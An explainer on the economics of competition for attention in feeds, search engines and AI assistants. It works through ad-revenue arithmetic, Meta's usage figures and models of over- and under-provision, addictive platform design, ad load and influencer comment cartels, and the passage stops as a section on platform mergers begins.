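# Competition for attention and the supply of useful answers in feeds, search engines and AI assistants

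## What do firms compete for when they compete for attention?

Firms that compete for attention compete for the limited time and mental effort that people can give to messages, content and services. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) traces this competition to the Paris press of 1836, when two daily newspapers, *La Presse* and *Le Siècle*, charged half as much as their competitors by selling advertising inserts. Search engines, video sites and social networks later cut the price to zero. In exchange, their users look at advertisements and give up data about themselves. AI assistants, conversational systems that use large language models to answer questions and carry out tasks, now compete for the same time.

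Economists worry that firms that compete for attention may put more effort into holding people's attention than is good for everyone concerned, and may neglect improvements that would help users but bring in no money.

### Attention as a scarce resource

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of the problem in a 1971 essay (excerpted at length on the blog Conversable Economist, 2015). He observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to divide their attention among too many demands.

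Simon concluded that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, counting the time they spent reading it. To use invented figures, a $3 paper that takes an hour to read costs $23 if the reader values that hour at $20. He also proposed that a good information system inside an organisation should absorb more information than it puts out, and so reduce the time a manager must spend receiving it. That standard is hard to meet for a business that earns more when people spend more time on its product.

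*Limited Attention as the Scarce Resource in an Information-Rich Economy* (Falkinger, 2005) models attention as scarce only when the total load of signals exceeds a threshold. People notice every signal until the load reaches that point, after which signals crowd each other out. If the load is twice the threshold and the receiver cannot add capacity by trying harder, each signal gets half the attention it would get without crowding, and a sender needs a signal twice as strong to be noticed at all.

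Attention is also rivalrous, meaning that one use of it rules out another. A day has a fixed length, so the minutes one service gains come from a rival service, or from sleep, work or friends. Belgroun and colleagues go further and call attention a commons, a shared resource like air or water that nobody can keep others from using, though they grant that the point is subtle. This is harder to accept, since a person can shut a service out by closing its app, but most of the economics requires only that attention be rivalrous.

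### How a free service earns money

The income of a service that lives on advertising is the product of four terms:

revenue = users × time per user × ad load × price per ad

Ad load is the amount of advertising per unit of use. Suppose a service has one million users who each spend half an hour a day on it and see 20 ads an hour, and advertisers pay one cent each time a user sees an ad. The service earns 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 20 × $0.01, or $100,000 a day. A design change that lengthens the average visit by a tenth adds $10,000 a day if nothing else changes.

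Much of the public evidence on these terms comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, holds no monopoly in social media. One witness said that "if you have less hours, you show less ads". EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* puts daily use among US adults at 38 minutes for Facebook and Instagram together and 18 to 19 minutes for TikTok.

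Meta's accounts allow a rough check of the formula. Multiplying users, time and ad load gives the number of ads shown, which companies report as ad impressions. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that impressions rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026 and the average price per ad rose 14%. Together these imply that advertising revenue grew about 25%. It grew 26%, to $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion total revenue.

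For the previous quarter, Meta (2026) reported 3.60 billion daily users, 3% more than a year earlier, and 14% more ad impressions. The average user therefore saw about 11% more ads. It is unclear from the accounts whether people stayed longer or Meta showed them more ads per minute. Advertising brought in $59.36 billion that quarter, or roughly 18 cents per daily user per day.

The four terms affect one another, because people dislike ads and some use a platform less when it shows more of them. Facebook withholds all ads from a small group of users, and according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, those users spend 7% more time on the platform. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would get them to use Facebook only 3% more often. Because these responses are so weak, extra ads can raise revenue. In the invented example above, raising the load from 20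 to 22 ads an hour would lift revenue by almost 9%, even if users spent 1% less time. Meta sets the load for each user and shows more ads to those it expects to tolerate them. In the second half of 2025, it also moved ads between users and sessions on Facebook. Susan Li, its finance chief, said the effect on revenue was almost four times that of raising the ad load (Marketing Brew, 2026).

A flat subscription changes the sum. Revenue is then the number of subscribers times the fee, and an extra hour of use brings in nothing. Under payment per use, revenue is the number of uses times the price of each. Suppose a person gets the same 100 questions answered in a month, but the service takes 20 hours over it instead of 10. With 20 ads an hour at one cent each, a $10 subscription, or a charge of five cents a question, the firm's monthly income from that person would be:

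| How the firm charges | 10 hours of use | 20 hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $2 | $4 |
| Flat subscription | $10 | $10 |
| Payment per question | $5 | $5 |

Running the service costs money too, so under the subscription the extra ten hours lose the firm money unless they make the person more likely to renew. Payment per use rewards speed only if the firm charges for the finished job. A firm that charges by the minute or by the word has the same reason to prolong use as one that sells ads. Many firms combine these models. *Digital Attention Intermediaries* (Peitz, 2024) notes that Spotify and YouTube offer both a free version with ads and a paid one without, and that Netflix added a cheaper plan with ads in November 2022.

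### Time spent and value received

Suppose a person's boiler has lost pressure, and they want to know which valve to open. One service gives the answer in ten seconds, while another gives the same answer after ten minutes of introductory video and half-relevant pages. If the answer is worth $2 to this person and their time is worth $12 an hour, the quick service costs them about three cents of time and leaves them $1.97 better off. The slow one costs them $2 of time, so they end up no better off, even before counting the irritation.

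Consumer surplus is the value users get from a service, minus the money and time they spend on it and the nuisance they put up with. The fast service leaves users with more surplus, but a firm's usage statistics rank the slow one higher because it records sixty times as much use. At 20 ads an hour and one cent an ad, the delay earns the firm about three cents and costs the user almost two dollars.

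The boiler is an easy case because the person wants to spend as little time on it as possible. With a film or a conversation, the time is a large part of what the person came for, and an hour may be worth more than ten minutes. Someone who wants to understand heating systems may also prefer the longer explanation. The number of minutes alone therefore does not show whether a person got more value or less.

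The same difficulty affects the evidence on advertising. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia inferred from the 7% figure that users only slightly prefer fewer ads. It added that fewer than 0.01% of users had taken Meta's ad-free versions in Europe, which cost €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. The sales figure is good evidence that few people will pay that much to avoid ads. The 7% figure is weaker evidence, because it measures how much people change their use and doesn't measure how much the ads annoy those who stay.

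### Time, return visits and completed tasks

Engagement is how much people use a service, measured in minutes, clicks, messages or queries. People in the industry often treat it as interchangeable with two other measures, retention and task completion. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Task completion is whether people finished what they came to do, and a useful answer is a response that lets them do so quickly.

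Time spent, retention and task completion can differ widely, as the example of the boiler owner shows. If the ten-second answer works and the owner returns next month with a question about radiators, time spent is low, retention is good and the task is complete. If the owner searches for ten minutes, gives up and calls a plumber, time spent is high and the task is incomplete. The owner may also come back the next day because the first answer was wrong, which would still improve the retention figure.

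Meta's own experiments show how time and retention differ as measures of success. When it introduced Reels, a stream of short videos by strangers chosen by an algorithm, it withheld them from a control group of Instagram users. The people with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Most of the additional time came from longer visits. Reels would have looked like a solid improvement to a team that judged it by retention, but a far greater success to one that judged it by time. The ruling gives no figures on whether people got what they opened the app for.

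In another test, Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time spent hardly changed in either group, although users say in surveys that they want to see more from their friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the behaviour as a better guide to what people want than the surveys. The result could also mean that friends' posts matter to people in a way that doesn't affect how long they scroll.

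The court still chose time spent as the best single measure of market share. Most people have several free apps, so counting users would count the same people repeatedly. Time also tracks advertising income. Executives testified that almost everyone has already signed up and that "the competition is about marginal time". The court acknowledged that the measure overstates the importance of video apps, because watching a video takes longer than scrolling past a picture.

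These are good reasons to measure a competitor's size by time, but they don't make time a good evaluation metric, the number a firm uses to decide whether to keep a product change. A firm that keeps every change that increases the time users spend will keep the slow boiler answer.

### Too much and too little

Economists judge whether any of this is excessive against the social optimum, the level of an activity that maximizes total net benefit to everyone affected, including users, advertisers, the firm, its rivals and bystanders. Over-provision means more of the activity than this, and under-provision means less. Both terms describe a particular activity rather than screen time as such, so a firm can over-provide notifications and under-provide quick answers at the same time.

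Over-provision comes mainly from business stealing, in which a firm gains only what its rivals lose. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on notifications that bring it $3 million in advertising revenue, of which $2.8 million would otherwise have gone to other services. The firm comes out $2 million ahead, but the firms as a group have spent $1 million to gain $200,000. The spending was wasteful unless users or advertisers got at least $800,000 of benefit from the notifications.

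Under-provision arises when a firm cannot charge for the benefits it creates. If $1 million of engineering would save users time worth $5 million but raise the firm's revenue by only $400,000, the firm will not do the work. Both forces can affect the same decision, and formal models of attention-seeking are used to work out the details that determine which one prevails.

Belgroun and colleagues point to negative externalities, harms to others that firms do not pay for, as another reason for over-provision. Their examples range from political polarisation to poor sleep. Polarisation fits the definition, since it affects people who never open the app. Poor sleep mostly harms the user, who is a party to the exchange. Users who foresee it have already weighed it against the pleasure of staying up. If they do not foresee it, or cannot stop, the problem is one of information or self-control, and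 the remedy may differ.

### Feeds, search engines and AI assistants

Peitz defines an attention intermediary as a platform that attracts viewers' attention and allocates it to those who seek it, such as advertisers. Intermediaries differ in what they sell. A feed is a stream of content that a platform selects and orders for each user, who often opens it with no particular task in mind. Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends; recommended videos from strangers take up most of the rest. Ads appear between the posts, so the platform sells advertisers the time users spend on the feed.

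People who use a search engine have just typed in what they want. Google auctions sponsored links against those queries, and a single query from someone about to buy a boiler can be worth more than a long evening of idle browsing. Peitz therefore regards time on the platform as an important metric for YouTube and Facebook but leaves open how important it is for Google Search.

An AI assistant can learn what a person wants and then do the job itself, which leaves fewer pages to put ads on. Its owner may earn money from subscriptions, usage charges, advertising or a share of purchases. Meta's personal agent, Muse, is an early case of the last of these. EconoTimes reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in its first six weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, estimated that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day. Shopping was the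 most common use, with an average purchase above $200, and Meta named commerce fees and subscriptions as possible sources of income. A 1% fee on a $200 purchase would bring in $2 whether the conversation took ten seconds or ten minutes. Such a fee would give the firm a reason to encourage the purchase but not to waste the buyer's time.

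## When do firms put too much effort into getting attention, and when too little?

Business stealing, where a firm gains customers at its rivals' expense, pushes firms to put too much effort into getting attention, while benefits they can't charge for push them to put in too little. A small example shows when each effect is larger.

### An illustration with two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a fixed amount of advertising revenue, V. Each decides how much effort to put into attracting users, for instance by sending reminders about new content, and they split V in proportion to their efforts. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. If the first firm's effort is e₁ and the second's is e₂, the first firm's profit is

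profit = V × e₁ / (e₁ + e₂) − e₁² / 2

Each unit of effort is also worth b to users. The service is free, so the firms cannot charge for this.

The first firm keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. That unit brings in V × e₂ / (e₁ + e₂)² and costs e₁. Since the firms are alike, they settle on the same effort, e, and the condition becomes

V / (4e) = e, which gives e = √V / 2

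The best effort for everyone is different. It doesn't depend on V, because the two firms together receive V however hard they try. It maximizes the benefit to users, 2be, minus the firms' combined costs, e², so it is e = b, or zero if b is negative.

If V is 16, each firm chooses an effort of 2, receives 8 and has 6 left after costs. Whether that is too much depends on b:

| Value to users of a unit of effort (b) | Effort each firm chooses | Best effort | Net benefit at the firms' choice | Net benefit at the best effort |
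|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The firms make the same choice in every row because they don't take b into account. They put the same effort into a useful reminder, an irritating one, and a design that makes the service hard to put down. That effort is too high whenever √V / 2 is greater than b, which is more likely when a lot of money is at stake and users gain little.

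Total effort rises with the number of firms. With four firms instead of two and the same V, each firm's effort falls from 2 to about 1.7, but their combined effort rises from 4 to almost 7. If the two original firms agreed to stop competing, effort would fall almost to zero, since they could split V without it. Users would benefit from such an agreement if b were −1 and lose from it if b were 3.

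Letting firms charge users for what they provide can lead them to put in too much effort. If b is 3 and each firm can collect all of it, each chooses an effort of 4. This is more than the best effort of 3 because the firms are also competing for V. The net benefit is 8, the same as when they could charge nothing and chose an effort of 2.

The illustration's least realistic assumption is that V is fixed. When effort attracts advertisers or users who would otherwise have stayed away, part of a firm's gain is new value, so there is less reason to call the effort excessive.

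### Contests for a fixed amount of attention

Hefti's *Limited Attention, Competition and Welfare* models a market in which a firm's chance of being noticed depends on its effort relative to other firms'. Shoppers can consider only a few of the products on sale. Each product is like a ball in an urn, and the more effort a firm makes to get noticed, the heavier its ball and the more likely a shopper is to draw it. If the shopper draws only one ball, a firm's chance equals its share of total effort, as in the illustration. If every firm doubles its effort, their chances stay the same but their costs rise. Firms make this effort only when there are more products than shoppers can consider, because otherwise shoppers notice every product anyway.

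Hefti's shoppers also differ in their tastes, which the model represents as points on a circle, with the products spaced evenly around it. Each product sells for t/R more than it costs to make, where t measures how much shoppers dislike a poor match and R is the number of products they can consider. If t is $12 and R is 3, this margin is $4, whether there are four products or 400. If shoppers could consider every product, the margin would fall to $1 with 12 products.

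More products also make it harder to find a good one. Suppose the circle is a kilometre around and people can consider three products. If only three are on sale, the nearest is on average 83 metres from a person's ideal. If thousands are on sale and people notice three at random, the nearest of those three is on average 125 metres away. Hefti finds that the harm can be even greater when people choose how carefully to look, because they look less carefully when there are more products. Firms can then charge more, and the higher profits attract more firms.

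This makes it harder to say how much the wasted effort harms shoppers. In Hefti's model, new firms enter until profits disappear. If firms spent less on getting noticed, the money would pay for setting up still more products, and shoppers would end up with worse matches.

Falkinger finds that competition gives the efficient result until signals start to crowd each other out. After that, firms send stronger signals but people still notice the same number of products, so any spending beyond the original minimum is wasted.

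Firms can spend large amounts unnecessarily on getting attention. Suppose a fifth of what people spend on products is the firms' margin over production costs. In Falkinger's model, new firms enter until the cost of getting noticed uses up all of that margin. If the firms' signals add up to twice what people can take in without crowding, half of this cost, or a tenth of consumer spending, is unnecessary because it only pays for firms to outdo each other's signals. People in this crowded economy are still better off than people in one with too few products to fill their attention, because they have more to choose from.

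Falkinger shows that a tax on each unit of signal strength would remove the waste if the government returned the proceeds to consumers. The right rate is zero when attention has only just become scarce, and it rises with crowding. In the two-firm example with V = 16 and b = 1, a tax of 3 per unit would cut each firm's effort from 2 to 1. But if b were 3, the firms would need a subsidy of about 1.67 per unit, so a regulator has to know roughly what the effort is worth to users before choosing between a tax and a subsidy.

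Hefti and Falkinger both assume that a stronger signal gives people no additional information. In Falkinger's model, people can judge a message only after they have noticed it, so its content cannot affect whether they notice it. That seems to describe bright packaging or a red badge on an app fairly well. It fits search results less well if firms can rise in the ranking by writing better pages. Such effort has a positive b and may be worth its cost even when attention is full.

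How hard firms compete also depends on how much attention people pay. Anderson and de Palma (2012), in *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age*, model an economy in which firms compete on price within their own sector and for attention with firms in every sector. In this model, advertising volume is highest when people pay a moderate amount of attention, a pattern Anderson and de Palma call the "information hump".

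Firms have most reason to advertise when people notice some ads but not too many. If people hardly ever notice ads, sending them brings in little. If people notice a great many, they see several offers for the same thing, and competition lowers prices and profits. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of recipients notice an ad and each of them brings in $10 of profit. The ad is then worth 10 cents per recipient. If 10% notice it and profit falls to $6 each, it is worth 60 cents. If 80% notice it but profit falls to 50 cents each, it is worth 40 cents.

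Anderson and de Palma conclude that there is too much advertising overall, although each sector has the right share of it. This result again depends on the assumption that attention is limited. An ad that gets noticed takes attention from another ad, and the sender ignores that loss. Because the shares are right, the result supports an across-the-board reduction more than limits on particular industries.

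### Too many ads or too few

A free service that sells advertising has to decide how much of it to show. Each ad annoys viewers but lets a firm reach people who want its product, and the service takes only part of the annoyance and part of the benefit into account. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 2005) studies this decision in a model of two television channels, where each viewer watches at most one. It is best to keep adding ads until the next one would annoy each viewer by more than reaching that viewer is worth to the advertiser.

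The channels care how much ads annoy viewers only if it makes them switch over or switch off, which pushes the channels towards showing too many ads. Competition for viewers pushes them towards showing fewer, because once they have chosen their programmes they have no other way to compete. Each channel is also the only seller of access to its own viewers, so it can keep the price of an ad high by selling fewer ads.

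Some invented numbers show how these forces combine. Suppose reaching a viewer is worth 10 cents to the keenest advertiser, and the value falls by one cent with each additional ad. The channels are "different" if the most committed viewer would lose 50 cents by watching the other one, and "similar" if that viewer would lose only 10 cents. As long as everyone keeps watching one channel or the other, the model's equations give these averages per programme:

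| Annoyance per ad | Channels | Best number of ads | Number the channels show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Different | 8 | 4.5 |
| 2 cents | Similar | 8 | 2.9 |
| 8 cents | Different | 2 | 3.2 |
| 8 cents | Similar | 2 | 1.1 |

There are too many ads only in the third row, where ads are very annoying and viewers are reluctant to switch. Anderson and Coate prove that there is always a critical level of annoyance, with too few ads below it and too many above it. This level is higher when the channels are closer substitutes. In this example it is about 6.5 cents for the different channels and 9 cents for the similar ones.

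They also find that total benefit can rise if one company owns both channels. A single owner has less reason to cut ads to keep viewers from switching, which helps if competition has pushed the number of ads too low.

The critical level would be hard to find for a real service. Facebook's test without ads showed how much ads shorten people's visits, but a firm already takes that into account because shorter visits cost it money. Finding the level would also require measuring how much ads annoy the people who stay, which the test did not do.

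A modern platform would probably also show more ads than the model predicts. Anderson and Coate acknowledge that a channel has less power over advertisers when viewers move between channels. Most people now use several free apps, so an advertiser who finds one app too expensive can often reach the same person on another.

Governments have mostly acted as if there were too many ads. When Anderson and Coate wrote, private television channels could show an average of 7 minutes of advertising an hour in the United Kingdom, 6 in France and 9 in Germany. The United States had no general limit, and ads and other breaks took up more than 20 minutes an hour on some network programmes. Anderson and Coate knew of no government that subsidised advertising, although in their model more advertising would sometimes be better. Shacham (2020) used data from Israeli television to estimate a model in which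 a limit on ads can affect the quality of programmes, and found that Israel's limit was too strict.

The supply of programmes can also be too low or too high. Advertisers provide all the revenue, so a programme that viewers would love may never appear if reaching those viewers is worth little to advertisers. A free service may fail to supply quick, useful answers for the same reason. But the market may also support two channels where one would be better, because the second takes part of its revenue from the first.

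### Firms that would rather be overlooked

Some firms do better when customers pay them less attention. For example, a shop with loyal customers has little to gain if those customers start comparing prices. *Competing for Consumer Inattention* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Rozen, 2014) models such firms.

Each market in the model has a well-known leader and a less visible challenger. Shoppers know the leaders' prices, but finding out a challenger's price takes attention, and some shoppers can check only a few markets. These shoppers check the markets where the leader is most expensive, because they expect to save the most there. A person who orders groceries from a saved list, for example, might look for alternatives only to the items that seem expensive. A leader can therefore avoid a comparison by cutting its price until shoppers prefer to check other markets.

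Suppose there are two products, each worth $1 to every shopper and costing nothing to make. The model's profit formulas give the average amount a shopper spends on both:

| Shoppers who never compare | Shoppers who can check one market | Shoppers who can check both | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% | $0.68 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | $0.60 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | $1.12 |

Shoppers become less attentive with each step from the first row to the third, but they pay less in the second row than in the first, and almost twice as much in the third as in the second. The effect on prices depends on which shoppers stop looking. Shoppers who can check one market choose it by comparing the leaders' prices, so each leader tries to be the cheaper one. The leaders don't have this incentive to keep prices down when shoppers never compare.

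The firms in this model waste no effort. Everyone always buys both products, so the total benefit is constant and prices only determine how shoppers and firms divide it. The result also does not carry over directly to free services, which have no price to cut. But it is a reason not to assume that people get a better deal whenever they are more attentive. De Clippel and colleagues derive the opposite result for shoppers who are at least partly attentive.

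### Attention that benefits someone else

Creators may invest too little in the quality of their work because others collect part of the benefit, and they may draw too little attention to each other for the same reason. If an influencer, someone firms pay to promote products on social media, comments on another person's Instagram post, Instagram becomes more likely to show that post to the influencer's followers. This helps the post's author reach more people, but the influencer risks boring those followers.

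*Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2026) models influencers' choice of which posts to comment on. It places their topics on a circle, where a larger angle between two topics means they differ more. Followers enjoy posts on similar topics and dislike irrelevant ones. An influencer who comments bears all of the harm from showing followers something irrelevant but receives only part of the benefit from a good match. If influencers receive half the benefit, they comment only when the topics are within about 27 degrees of each other. The best limit for everyone is at least 45 degrees, and higher if the advertising that comes with the posts is valuable. Influencers therefore skip many comments worth making.

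They can solve this problem by forming a group in which every member has to comment on the others' posts. Members then receive about as much attention as they give. But they also earn advertising money from the comments, and they give it more weight than their followers' interests. Suppose each member has 1,000 followers and a perfect match brings in as much advertising income as the match is worth. The best limit for everyone is still about 45 degrees, but members do best when the group requires comments on topics up to 63 degrees apart, so a remedy for too little effort can lead to too much, as in the two-firm illustration.

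The 63-degree figure is calculated for advertisers who know the group's rules and pay accordingly. In practice, many advertisers count comments without knowing how well the commenters' interests match the post. A small group can then add irrelevant comments without noticeably lowering the price advertisers pay. If there is enough advertising money to earn, each group does best by requiring comments regardless of topic, and on average these comments are worth nothing to followers or advertisers. When every group does this, the price falls, and even the members would be better off if there were fewer groups. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar show that if advertisers could see how well interests matched, no group would require comments on topics more than 90 degrees apart.

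Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar collected the records of nine such groups on the messaging app Telegram. Six accepted influencers on any topic, and the other three specialised in fitness and health, fashion and beauty, or travel and food. Before submitting a post, members had to like and comment on at least the previous five posts, and software enforced the rule. The records covered 220,893 posts, which the researchers matched to 21,068 Instagram users.

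To judge how relevant the comments were, the researchers used AI models to measure how similar each author's Instagram content was to that of three kinds of user: group members who had to comment on the author's first post in the group, a person from outside the groups who had chosen to comment on it, and users picked at random. On a scale where a random user scores zero and a voluntary commenter scores 100%, members of the general groups scored between 3% and 18%, depending on the measure and sample, and members of the specialised groups between 60% and 85%. An advertiser who paid $100 for comments from a general group, believing them to be voluntary, would get between $3 and $18 of value.

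A separate analysis of topics produced a similar result. Voluntary commenters posted about the author's main topic 42% of the time, compared with 22% for commenters from the general groups.

This is good evidence that groups without a topic restriction produce poor matches. The dollar values are less certain, because the study did not observe sales and instead used similarity of content to measure what a comment is worth to an advertiser. The evidence that influencers comment too little when left alone is weaker still, because this is a result of the model, and the data do not count the useful comments that nobody made. The specialised groups may do some good, but the study does not establish this.

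The effort that goes into getting attention depends largely on how advertisers pay. Paying for past engagement rewards influencers as much for irrelevant comments as for relevant ones. During the period of the Telegram data, only 19% of firms that used influencers reported tracking sales; in a more recent industry survey, the share was about 29%. In 2024, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission banned buying and selling fake followers and views, but the ban does not directly cover influencers who trade comments with each other.

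## Does competition make services better or more addictive?

Competition can make services better or more addictive. When users have an alternative, a firm has to offer them more to keep them. But the firm can also take attention from its rivals by making its service harder to put down. The outcome depends mainly on how much attention people have to spare and whether they foresee the harm.

### How a service can get worse and still hold people longer

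In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) study design choices that sacrifice quality for attention, such as intrusive notifications, infinite scrolling and loot boxes, which give video-game players randomly selected virtual items. Each platform in their model chooses how addictive to be. A user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides attention among them, up to a cap. Paying attention to a platform takes time the user could spend on something else. The platforms are free and earn more when they get more attention.

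A higher d makes any given amount of time on a platform worth less to the user but makes the next minute worth more. One formula with both properties is

value of a platform to the user = 1 − e^(d − a)

where a is the time the user spends there, say in hours, and e is about 2.718. If d is zero, an hour is worth 0.63 and a further six minutes add 0.035. If d is 0.5, the hour is worth only 0.39, but the further six minutes add 0.058. The user has more reason to avoid the second platform, and more reason to stay after joining it.

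Ichihashi and Kim derive this pattern from habit. People compare today's use with what they are used to, and an addictive platform raises that benchmark, so they need more time to get the same satisfaction. The pattern can also arise without addiction. A platform that demands a lot of personal data at sign-up is less attractive to join, but it can use the data to make each later minute more rewarding.

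### One platform or two

Suppose the user has two hours available, and each hour spent on a platform subtracts 0.1 from the user's benefit. A single platform gets both hours even if d is zero, because even the last minute adds more benefit than it subtracts. Raising d would not gain the platform any more time, so it chooses zero, and the user's net benefit is 1 − e^(−2) − 0.2, or about 0.665.

With two platforms at d = 0, the user would spend an hour on each and get a benefit of about 1.064. This is more than one platform would provide, because the first hour on a second platform is worth more than another hour on the same one. But each platform can now gain by becoming more addictive. If one raises d to 0.2, the user moves six minutes from the other platform to it. The user's benefit falls to 0.987, but dropping the more addictive platform would reduce it to 0.665, so the user keeps both.

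The other platform has the same reason to raise its own d. They stop only when the user is about to drop one of them, which happens when using both is worth no more than using one:

2 × (1 − e^(d − 1)) − 0.2 = 1 − e^(d − 2) − 0.2

This gives a d of about 0.51 and leaves the user with a benefit of about 0.575. Each platform still gets one hour, the same as if both had kept d at zero. The user loses almost half of the possible benefit and is worse off with two platforms than with one.

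The comparison reverses when the user has more time. With an attention cost of 0.1 an hour, the model gives:

| Hours available | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's benefit, one platform | User's benefit, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 0.400 | 0.488 |
| 9 | 6.70 | 3.57 | 0 | 0.313 |

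A user with more than about 2.3 hours available would leave some of that time unused on a single platform with d = 0, so the platform raises d to fill it. At nine hours, the platform is so addictive that the user gains nothing from joining. Two competing platforms cannot go that far, because the user could drop one and spend more time on the other. The user is better off with two platforms than with one when more than about 3.4 hours are available.

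Ichihashi and Kim interpret the cap both as a literal number of free hours and as a measure of how far addictive features can lengthen a person's total use. Competition tends to make apps worse if these features mostly move time from one app to another, but it tends to restrain the features if they mostly take time from sleep, work or friends. Applying this to Meta's Reels experiment would require knowing how much of the extra time on Instagram came from rival apps.

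### What the result depends on

At two hours, a single platform earns the same at any level of addictiveness d from zero to about 1.78, above which the user would refuse to join. Ichihashi and Kim assume that the platform chooses the level best for the user. If it chose the highest level instead, the user would gain nothing from joining, and competition would make the user better off.

They remove this problem by making addictiveness costly to build. If two hours are available, each hour of attention earns a platform 1, and an addictiveness level of d costs it d², a single platform now strictly prefers d = 0. Two competing platforms each choose d = 0.25, and the user gets 0.855. That is less than the 1.064 two platforms would provide at d = 0, but more than the 0.665 from a single platform, because the second service adds variety.

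To separate these effects, Ichihashi and Kim also compare two competing platforms with the same two platforms acting together to maximise their joint profit. In this comparison, competition harms the user if attention is scarce enough, or if addictiveness is expensive enough to build, even when attention is plentiful. The firms also lose, because in the example each spends 0.0625 on addictive features and gets the same hour it would have had without them. Both would therefore gain from an agreed limit on addictiveness.

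The harm also depends on people using several services at once. If each user could join only one platform, users in this model would all choose the least addictive one, and competition would drive addictiveness to zero. Most people use several free apps, so the assumption seems reasonable for feeds.

### Usage caps

A limit on total use can make platforms less addictive by reducing the time they can gain. The Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act, a US bill, proposed that companies limit the time people spend on their services. In the five-hour example with a single platform, a cap of 2.3 hours would reduce d from 2.70 to zero and raise the user's benefit from 0.40 to 0.67.

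A cap on total time helps less when there are two platforms, because they still compete for the hours allowed. Limiting total use to 2.5 hours would reduce addictiveness (d) from 1.82 to 0.71 and raise the user's benefit from 0.49 to 0.58. With a cap of 2.3 hours on each platform instead, neither could gain time by becoming more addictive, so both could keep d at zero, and the user's benefit would rise to 1.34.

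Ichihashi and Kim find that people would not bring this about by setting their own limits. One person's limit does not affect how a platform designs its service, so each person prefers to keep the full allowance, even though everyone could benefit if all accepted a limit. This reasoning concerns only the effect on platform design, and a person with poor self-control might have other reasons to set a timer.

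### Charging users instead of selling their attention

Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms choose zero addictiveness if they charge a fixed fee and sell no ads, because a better service lets them charge more. But users may still prefer free, more addictive services.

In the two-hour example, a single platform would charge 0.665, all that its service is worth to the user, and leave the user with nothing. Two platforms would each charge about 0.40, the benefit that the second one adds for the user. After paying both fees, the user would keep about 0.265 of the total benefit of 1.064, compared with 0.575 when the platforms compete for attention.

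The difference comes from how much a user gains by dropping one platform and moving that hour to the other. The extra hour is worth only 0.23 at d = 0, so the threat to leave is weak and the platforms can charge a high price. At d = 0.51 it is worth 0.39, which makes the threat stronger, so the platforms have to leave the user with more.

Ichihashi and Kim prove that users always do better under competition for attention when there are at least two platforms and users have a fixed amount of attention that they lose nothing by giving. The result covers only the users' share of the benefit. In the example, firms also receive fees of about 0.80, and whether the total benefit is larger than under advertising depends on how much advertisers value an hour of attention.

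### Why ad load is different

More ads make a service less attractive to join and the next minute on it less enjoyable, so a platform that adds them loses goodwill and its users spend less time there. A more addictive design, by contrast, increases the time users spend.

Anderson and Peitz (2020), in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity*, model viewers who divide their time between several media platforms and other activities. Ads replace part of the content. In one simple version of the model, a viewer spends 75% of the available time on a platform with no ads and gets a benefit of 2. If ads take up a third of the programme, the viewer's time there falls to 67% and the benefit to 1.73. In this model, total viewing time and viewers' benefit always rise and fall together, so viewing time shows whether viewers are better off.

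That measure would fail badly for addictiveness. When the single platform in the five-hour example raises d from zero to 2.70, the user spends five hours on it instead of 2.3, but the benefit falls from 0.67 to 0.40.

In Anderson and Coate's model of television, competition for viewers reduced ad load. Anderson and Peitz show that it can have the opposite effect when people can absorb only a limited number of ads. Suppose a viewer sees 20 ads and remembers 10 of them. If viewing time stayed the same, a platform with 10% of it could get 82% more ads remembered by doubling the number it shows. A platform with the other 90% would gain only 5% by doubling its ads, because most of the ads it crowded out would be its own. When more platforms divide the audience, each platform's extra ads crowd out fewer of its own, so they all show more ads.

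In the main version of this model, viewers still gain from a new platform if all the platforms are equally attractive, because they value the added variety more than they dislike the additional ads. A less attractive newcomer can leave them worse off. US television offers some support for the prediction that smaller platforms show more ads. According to Nielsen data for 2009 and 2013, average commercial time was higher on cable networks than on broadcast networks, which have larger audiences. But a UBS report attributed heavy ad loads at low-rated networks to revenue pressure, which would produce the same pattern.

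*Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models platforms that earn money only from ads. In this model, heavy advertising drives away contributors who care about quality, and competition through ad load can leave only one platform in the market. Subscriptions could weaken the effect of heavy advertising by letting some users avoid it.

### Platform mergers and the market for products

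If competition makes services more addictive, a merger might help. Ichihashi and Kim mention acquisitions as one way for a firm to take account of the attention that one service takes from another. *Attention Oligopoly* (Prat and Valletti, 2021) identifies a drawback of such mergers that people would notice when shopping rather than when using a feed.

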